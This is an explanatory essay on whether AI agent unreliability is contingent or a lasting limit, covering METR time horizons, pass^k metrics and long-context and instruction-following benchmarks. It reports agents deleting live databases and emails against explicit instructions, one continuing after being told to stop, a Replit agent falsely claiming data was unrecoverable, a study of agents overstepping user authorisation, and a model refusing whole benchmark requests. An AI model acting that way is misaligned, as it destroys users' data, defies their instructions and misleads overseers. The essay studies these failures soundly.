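# Is the unreliability of AI agents an engineering problem or a lasting limit?

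## What does it mean to call agent unreliability a lasting limit?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools and reading the results. People use agents to change code, manage databases, answer customers and sort email, but agents fail in ways that users find hard to foresee. An agent may misread an instruction, drop one halfway through a long job, or complete a task one day and fail at it the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by the AI company Anthropic of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI.

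Some people see AI agents' failures as defects of a young technology that larger models, better training and better tools will remove. Others think that ambiguous instructions, the randomness of the models and errors that build up over long tasks set a limit that no engineering can remove. Part of the disagreement is about the word "limit", which people use for at least four different claims.

### How an agent works

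A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same starting text can therefore lead to different continuations. A small difference early on, such as opening one file before another, can change what an agent does for the rest of a run.

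A second layer of software, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, turns the model into an agent. When the model writes a command ("search the inbox", "run this test"), the harness carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* summarizes this as "LLMs (large language models) autonomously using tools in a loop". The loop makes agents useful, but it also means that an early mistake can change the files or records that every later step depends on.

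A model works from the text in its context window, which has a fixed length. Instructions, tool results and the model's own earlier output share this space, and the model has no other memory of the task unless the harness provides one, such as a file of notes. When a long job nearly fills the window, many harnesses use compaction, in which the model summarizes the work so far and the harness starts a new window from that summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the new window holds the summary and the five most recently opened files. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. An instruction given at the start of a job can be lost this way.

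### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does what it can do, including when conditions change a little. The difference between them grows quickly over repeated runs. If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs of a task, and the runs are independent, it has a 99.999999% chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs but only about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding in all eight.

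Researchers have a measure for each of these. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs, and it suits work where someone can pick out the good attempt, such as code that comes with tests. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for work like customer service, where a correct refund on the fourth call does not make up for a wrong one on the third. To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task n times and compute the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 80%. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all its tasks.

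That averaging matters because agents with the same success rate can behave very differently. Suppose one agent always solves the same 90 tasks out of a hundred and always fails the other ten, while a second has a 90% chance of solving each task. Both score 90% on a single try. Over eight tries, the steady agent still scores 90% on both measures, while the erratic agent scores nearly 100% on pass@8 and 43% on pass^8. The erratic agent is more capable, because it can sometimes solve any of the tasks, but it is less reliable. Users can learn which ten tasks not to give the steady agent, but they can't learn which tasks the erratic agent will fail.

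Real agents fall somewhere between. In the shop-assistant part of τ-bench, a second model plays a customer by following fixed instructions, and the agent must leave the shop's database in exactly the right state. GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark appeared in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of these tasks in a single try, but on only about 25% in all eight of eight tries. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded all eight times on only about 2% of them. So GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally. Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, whose wording changed from run to run.

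Repeating a task tests only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues also measure how well an agent copes with small changes in conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. They break these parts down into twelve metrics. They argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability because a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a less capable one can be dependable within its range.

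### Three failures

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, which he later recovered. A human subordinate can fail in a similar way, by disregarding a clear order and then filing a false report.

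The second case looks more like fatigue or overload. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to take no action until she approved. It began deleting emails and continued after Yue sent messages telling it to stop. In the post that Willison (2026) quotes, she described running to the computer that hosted the agent "like I was defusing a bomb". In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says that the routine had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. She was not sure that this fully explained the failure, because she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings and thought she might have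 missed one.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's Reddit account of a July 2026 case best described as confusion. The developer had connected Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database. The agent ran a command that needs a scratch database, which the tool wipes before use, but gave it the address of the live one. The tool reset all 22 tables. Within minutes the agent stopped, checked for damage and reported its own error, and most of the content could be restored from backups and other sources. Such accidents have continued. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, from November 2026, describes how Claude deleted a Chicago professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while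 carrying out a request. Copies were later recovered from Dropbox.

The human parallels describe how these failures look but do little to explain their causes. Over a long job, the amount and quality of the text in an agent's context window change, but the agent does not tire, and a fresh window reverses the change at once. An agent's own explanations are also of little help in identifying causes. When Lemkin asked the Replit agent what had happened, it produced an account of panicking over empty query results. But a model generates such an account in the same way as any other text, and nobody has shown that this one matches the computation behind the deletion.

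Anecdotes like these also prove that such failures happen, but not whether they happen once in a hundred jobs or once in a million. And much of the damage came from how the systems were set up. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating test databases from live ones automatically, improving rollback and promising a mode in which the agent can only plan. These steps reduce the damage from the model's errors without making them less frequent. Antipov recommends similar measures for the developer whose website was wiped: separate test databases, read-only access by default, and human confirmation before any command that deletes data.

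### Four claims under one name

A contingent problem is a failing that better training, tools or organisation can remove at an affordable cost. Someone who denies that agent unreliability is contingent may be making any of these claims:

- **Residual error:** the chance of error never reaches zero.
- **A cost floor:** error cannot fall below some rate at a price that anyone would pay.
- **Missing information:** the agent can remove the error only with information from outside itself.
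- **A universal limit:** the error binds every intelligence, humans included.

Residual error is the weakest claim. It is almost certainly true, but very little follows from it. Even the fields that take safety most seriously do not aim for zero failures. Rabanser and colleagues list some of their targets. American aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, and the strictest level of a widely used industrial standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Passengers still fly even though the aviation target is above zero. An agent with residual error might fail once in ten jobs or once in a billion, so the practical question is how often it fails.

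A cost floor is a stronger claim, and it is incomplete without a rate, a task and a price. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan come close to naming the rate in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same research. For agents that act alone where the stakes are high, they think unreliability stops mattering only at an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. They also expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. Going from 90% to 99.999% takes four such cuts, so if each costs the same, the total is four times the cost of the first. That may be a great deal of money, but there is a floor only if each cut costs more than the last, or if a single cut already costs more than the work is worth. Any such floor also holds only for a particular time, because prices and methods change.

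Unreliability caused by missing information is a different case, because greater capability alone does not fix it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. A task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the automatic check looks in one particular place. Even a very intelligent agent can't deduce a location that nobody has given. Underspecification of this kind, where an instruction leaves open a choice that matters to the person who gave it, is common enough that τ-bench's designers had to search for it. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and rewrote the instructions until only one outcome was correct.

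It is harder to say how much of agents' misbehaviour comes from missing information. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from real cases of agents overstepping what their users had authorised, and ran four recent models on them. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning hardly helped (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high), as one would expect if the agents lacked information rather than reasoning. The rate was lower in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing (14.0% against 21.6%), but consulting may not be the cause, since those runs may have differed in other ways. Agents could also have avoided some of the oversteps without further information. In the paper's opening example, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some. The 19.2% therefore mixes gaps in the instructions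 with failures to follow them, and only the gaps support the claim about missing information. An agent that can contact the user can fill those gaps by asking, which takes some of the user's attention, so missing information limits only agents that work without contact.

The claim of a universal limit has the widest scope, but it leaves open how severe the limit is, so it needs one of the other claims to give it content. It is easy to accept that every intelligence has some residual error, but that claim is nearly empty. The strongest claim of the four would be that every intelligence, however advanced, must err often enough to spoil its plans. No record of failures by present models could establish this; it would take an argument from the nature of the tasks themselves. Such an argument would most likely rest on underspecification, which affects people too. Anthropic observes that two engineers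 can read the same specification and come away with different ideas of what the software should do in unusual cases. But a limit that applies to everyone gives humans no advantage over machines, so the comparison would depend on who errs less and recovers faster.

### Why the distinction matters

These distinctions matter to an argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Human armies and companies suffer from what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the many small difficulties that keep a plan from being carried out as intended. Some people argue that many AI copies running the same trained model would largely avoid friction, because they would not tire, quarrel or misunderstand one another. Others reply that present agents already lose their instructions, mistake one database for another and give different results on identical runs,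 so a force of copies would have friction of its own. If these failings are contingent, the reply is true of the agents of 2026 but is little evidence about a superintelligence. Residual error is not enough to support the reply, because one error in every billion actions would not slow the copies down. The reply holds only if there is a cost floor that stays high as capability grows, or if there are gaps in information that the copies cannot close in time.

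## How fast are the tasks that agents can finish getting longer?

The best-known evidence that agents' failings are not permanent is a chart from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. It gives each leading model a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. By November 2026 the best agents had a horizon of about one working week. This is strong evidence that agents are becoming more capable. How much it shows about reliability depends on how METR builds the chart and on how long the tasks are that agents can finish at success rates above 50%.

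### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a human from about a second to about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that checks the result. METR hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. A typical task has about four human attempts. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

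The agents then work from the same instructions. METR runs each agent about six to eight times on every task, records each run as a success or a failure, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve is S-shaped and gives the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the length at which the chance is one half, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging gives the horizon for any success rate:

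p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports that METR's time horizons at the time were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. So h is 137 minutes. At 80%, (1/p − 1) is 1/4, and solving 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β) gives a β of about 0.815. The formula then gives the horizon at any other success rate, such as about nine minutes at 90%.

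A horizon in hours describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times are for people new to the job. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

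### The trend and its revisions

METR's first paper on the subject, from March 2025, found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points, according to the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year*.

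In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then measured 14 models again. The doubling times changed as follows:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The overall figure stayed the same, but METR had reused its old estimates for the models from before 2023. The faster recent rates came largely from new scores for models it had already measured. The scores for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the choice of tasks accounts for some of the apparent acceleration. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks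 and relied on estimates for the rest.

Two months later METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty term had made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower the 80% horizons of all models. Removing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

By then METR had few tasks left that the leading model couldn't solve. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete tasks of 11 hours 59 minutes half the time. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably, Cotra writes. When an agent fails so few of the longest tasks, the data give little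 indication of the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. The length of the tasks that agents can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

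The 3.6-month figure is about 110 days, which lies between the January figures for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. So the horizon is growing much faster than the seven-month trend, but with no clear sign of further acceleration. The seven-month trend also proved too slow as a forecast. Cotra calculated that it implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours, or about half a working week, by the end of 2026.

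### How far the numbers depend on METR's choices

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizon estimates, often changing them by a factor of two in either direction. For example, Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, if METR leaves out the publicly available tasks. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR takes the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Using other reasonable curves also lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

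The estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest measured times are likely to be overestimated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its error was upward. METR roughly calculates that correcting for this would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

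*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Counting the attempts in which people failed, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, the opposite direction from METR's correction. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

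The doubling time should be more reliable than the horizons themselves. If the measured human times were all double their true values, every horizon would be doubled too, but the growth rate would be the same. An error changes the growth rate only if it affects long tasks more than short ones. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people. The long tasks would then look shorter relative to the short ones than they really are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

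Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption, that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. METR's curve implies that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. They replaced this straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, and fitted it to 26 models on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. An agent that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do many half-hour ones. Their version predicted held-out results better than the baseline on all twelve measures, and most of the gain came from models whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes.

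This matters more for reading particular jumps on the chart than for the overall trend, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. So the chart seems to track a real and steadily growing ability, but the hours are less certain. They also warn that the rise in difficulty with task length could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than any they studied, so going from a day-long horizon to a week-long one may not reflect the same gain in ability as going from twenty minutes to two hours.

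Outside software, the time a task takes a human is an even weaker guide to whether an agent can finish it. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with time horizons of very different lengths, but human time predicted AI success poorly on video understanding. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and automatic marking. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on the November update's tests of judgement than on coding. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that METR-style estimates at 80% success are 33 times the horizon that OpenAI's data imply for its own research work.

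### Agents and people on the same tasks

A fixed 50% standard doesn't account for how often people succeed. METR's human testers also failed, and more often on longer tasks. Fitting the same kind of curve to their results gives a human success rate at each task length. An agent does at least as well as the testers on tasks up to the length where its curve crosses theirs. For GPT-5, that length is about four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. According to the fitted curves, GPT-5 failed more than half of three-hour tasks, but the testers failed even more of them.

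The comparison breaks down when the two curves have nearly the same slope. Writing h₁ and β₁ for the agent and h₂ and β₂ for the testers, the curves cross where

log t = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

As β₁ approaches β₂, the denominator approaches zero, so a tiny change in either slope moves the crossing point enormously. The crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, which is not a meaningful measurement.

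The human results are also a weak baseline. METR gives them little weight because its testers had too little incentive to finish the long tasks, and the fitted human success rate falls to about 22% on the longest ones. If better-motivated people had succeeded about twice as often on those tasks, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would fall from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes. These data therefore cannot show whether agents are more reliable than people on long tasks. They do show that people also succeed less often as tasks get longer, so a falling success rate is not in itself evidence of a limit specific to machines.

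### What a horizon implies about reliability

A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success across tasks of that length, not its chance of success on each one. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's original horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

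Other models show the same pattern. If an agent's chance of success depended only on task length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should be unanimous, with all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. In a related result cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Merlet Echavarría found that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all four of four runs is on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, the four-run horizon of an agent with GPT-5's slope would be nearly eight times shorter. Some of the agreement between runs may be an artefact because, as Zhao notes, runs launched together share infrastructure and can fail together for that reason.

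Much of what the 50% figure counts as failure is therefore repeatable, and a user could in principle learn to avoid it. The horizon doesn't help users identify which tasks to avoid, because it gives only an average for all tasks of a certain length. An agent may always solve one task that takes a person two hours and never solve another of the same length.

METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success rates but none at 99%. For GPT-5, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds. Tasks that short are hard to design and to time people on, and METR would need many more of them, because an agent that fails once in a hundred runs produces few failures to measure. A few broken tasks could also spoil the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, METR expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

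If METR is right, agents are becoming more reliable on tasks of any fixed length. The formula gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of finishing a one-hour task. If its 50% horizon doubled three times and the slope stayed the same, the chance would be 91%. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about four doublings, or some 15 months at the November pace. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that agents doing unsupervised, high-stakes work would need a success rate of at least 99.9%. To reach that rate on one-hour tasks, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work. Getting there from a horizon of one working week would take about seven doublings, or two years. This calculation seems to show that agents are on track for such rates, which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt.

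The calculation relies on the part of the curve that METR has tested least. A logistic curve assumes that agents almost never fail very short tasks, but they still occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and these few failures strongly affect the fit. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Strictly better results lowered the headline figure because, without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper.

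METR also tried a curve that caps the success rate at 99.5%, because research had found that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. It predicted held-out results about as well as the ordinary curve did. At the current pace, the ordinary curve has agents reaching 99.9% on one-hour tasks in about two years, while the capped curve has them never reaching it, however long their 50% horizon grows, unless the cap rises. METR's data therefore support the forecast that average success on tasks of a given length will keep rising for as long as the trend lasts, but they are too coarse to show whether the error rate stops falling at one in 200 or one in 100,000.

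## How well do models now use long contexts and follow many instructions?

METR's success rates show how often agents fail, but not why. Two likely causes are easier to study separately: an agent may overlook something in a long context or fail to follow one of many instructions. In 2025, leading models often made both mistakes. By late 2026, they rarely made either on the tests researchers used a year earlier, though their performance still declines on longer inputs and harder tests.

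### Why long contexts are hard to use

A language model selects what to draw on through a mechanism called attention. For each token it writes, it computes a relevance score for every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines the information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In a longer context, more tokens share the same total. Suppose that only one of n tokens matters and that its score exceeds all the others by s. Its weight is then

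e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

If s is 9.2 and the context holds 10,000 tokens, the weight is about one half. With a million tokens, it falls to about 1%. Raising s to 13.8 brings it back to one half, so a context a hundred times longer needs a score advantage only 50% larger. Real models have many layers of attention, but this simple case suggests that training can offset dilution by irrelevant text. Passages that resemble the right one are a harder problem, because whatever raises the right passage's score tends to raise theirs too. If ten tokens have the same score, none can get more than a tenth of the weight.

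Models also get little practice with long contexts, because few training texts contain a detail that matters 100,000 tokens later. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributed poor use of long inputs to this lack of practice. The researchers made artificial contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with questions that required finding information in one segment of about 128 tokens or combining information from several. After training on these questions, a small model, Mistral-7B, largely stopped overlooking information in the middle of its context.

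How a model represents each token's position also matters. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adjusted this encoding in another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and raised its score on a demanding retrieval test from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000 tokens. Even with the adjustment, the model's score fell by about half between the two lengths.

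Finding one passage is also easier than combining several. If a model finds each passage 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, it finds all of five passages only 77% of the time, and it must still reason correctly from them. Researchers disagree about which step causes more trouble. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which required models to cite the sentences behind their answers, reports that the main difficulty is finding the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that extra length hurts performance even when a model finds everything it needs. Both could be right, since a model may fail mostly at finding passages and also reason less well when other text surrounds them.

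The context length a developer advertises is therefore a poor guide to how much text a model can use well. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of one million tokens for Anthropic's leading model, which is how much text the model accepts. How much text a model can handle and still perform well depends on the task. According to the website CodingFleet, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think found a single planted fact in a million tokens 99% of the time, but scored only 26.3% when it had to pick the right one of eight similar passages.

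### What researchers found between 2023 and 2025

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), which gave the problem its best-known name, tested models on two tasks. In one, models answered a question from a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and the position of that document varied. In the other, they looked up single values in a long list. According to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), accuracy was highest when the answer was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. No model did equally well at every position.

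Whether models do worse with facts in the middle of a long input depends on the model and the task. *HELMET* (2024) tested later models by placing facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The models generally did best with facts near the end, and on long inputs they often did better with the middle than with the beginning. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried eleven positions in a simple search task and found that position made no notable difference for newer models.

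By then many models had nearly perfect scores on needle-in-a-haystack tests, simple search tasks in which a model must find one sentence planted in a long text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) criticizes these tests because the planted sentence has nothing to do with the surrounding text, which makes it easier to find. A model can also often succeed by matching words in the question to words in the planted sentence.

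NoLiMa, a benchmark that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, removes matching words between the question and the passage that answers it. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering test, its score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. But NoLiMa also measures general knowledge. Chroma notes that 72.4% of its questions require facts from outside the text, such as which city the opera house is in.

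In July 2025, Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tried to isolate the effect of input length. It kept each question and the planted sentence that answered it the same and varied only the amount of other text, in nearly 200,000 calls to 18 models. Every model did worse as the input grew. The decline was steeper when the planted sentence was less similar to the question. Adding one sentence that resembled the answer but was wrong lowered scores further, and adding four lowered them more, as the arithmetic of attention would suggest. Models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays into random order than when it left the essays intact, and nobody has fully explained why.

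In a more realistic test, Chroma asked 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model saw either the whole history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did clearly better with the short version. Letting them reason before answering raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. Some of the gap arose because Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often replied that the history did not contain the answer when it did. Such replies are still failures, but they are safer than the confident wrong answers that GPT models gave more often when misleading sentences were present.

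### Scores in 2026

Developers now mostly use a harder retrieval test called MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model reads a long conversation in which a user has made several nearly identical requests, and must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third of eight. To do this, the model must find the right topic and also keep the replies apart and in order.

The scores below, listed roughly in order of the models' release, are for the version with eight similar requests and inputs of up to about a million tokens. They come from Anthropic's figures in AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, from CodingFleet and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

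| Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | AI Insight Log |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% | AI Insight Log |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | OpenAI |

*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns against comparing MRCR scores from different sources, because testers use different settings, including how much a model may reason before it answers. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, since OpenAI tested both models. On inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol fell 26.2 points short of a perfect score, and GPT-6 Astra fell 3.7 points short. On inputs half as long, Sol fell 8.5 points short and Astra got a perfect score. Willison suggests that OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent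 problems with long contexts.

Progress has not been steady, however. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6, and CodingFleet attributes the drop to calibration. If that means the newer model more often declined to answer when it was unsure, as earlier Claude models did in Chroma's tests, part of the drop reflects caution rather than lost ability. Either way, an agent that relied on Opus 4.6 to find things in a very long context could have become worse at it after the upgrade.

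GraphWalks tests reasoning more directly. The model gets a long list of connections between points with meaningless names and must trace the network outward from one of them, step by step. On inputs of a million tokens, CodingFleet lists scores of about 40% for Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5. Later Claude models scored much higher, with 68.1% for Opus 4.8 and 79.4% for Mythos 5, from June 2026, according to a copy of Anthropic's results that a reader posted in Hacker News' *System Card* thread. The remaining errors are hard to interpret because longer inputs also contain larger networks, which Chroma points out would be harder to trace at any length.

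GPT-6 Astra also scores much lower on reasoning over long inputs than on finding information in them. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra* lists an independent reasoning score of 81%. The reasoning and retrieval tests use different questions, so input length may not cause all of the remaining errors.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) measures long-context ability with a coding benchmark, ProgramBench. An agent gets a finished program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The work can fill the whole million-token window. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, Fable 5 passed 86.3%, and Opus 5 passed 85.4%. The task is closer to what agents do for users than finding sentences planted in a long text, but a failed check may reflect weak programming as easily as a forgotten detail.

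### Following many instructions

Tests of instruction following have also had to become harder. IFEval, from 2023, checks simple requests about things like length and capital letters, and the best score listed in LLM Reference's *IFEval* is 96.8. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, which asks a model to write a business report that includes a list of exact words, each counted as a separate instruction. The list grows from 10 words to 500 in steps of ten, with five runs at each length, and a program checks which words appear.

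The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the words when the list had 500, leaving out about 160. The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, included nearly every word up to about 150 instructions, after which the share they included fell. For others, such as GPT-4.1, the share fell at a roughly constant rate as the list grew. For the weakest, it dropped quickly and levelled off at between 7% and 15%. At around 150 to 200 instructions, models were more likely to follow those near the top of the list. This difference faded on very long lists, because the models missed instructions throughout.

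Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a repeat of the test in May 2026. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, first reran three of the old models and got results within about ten points of the originals. The newest models then included every word on a list of 500, so Arize built a vocabulary of 10,000 words to find where they began to fail. DeepSeek V4 Pro started leaving out words when the list reached around 750. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words on a list of 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

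Some of the failures at these lengths were new. Opus 4.7 sometimes refused the whole request, apparently because a safety filter reacted to chance combinations of words. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words, but beyond that it sometimes used its entire output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway, with a message that a coherent report containing so many required words would not fit within the response limits. Arize concedes that the message was partly right.

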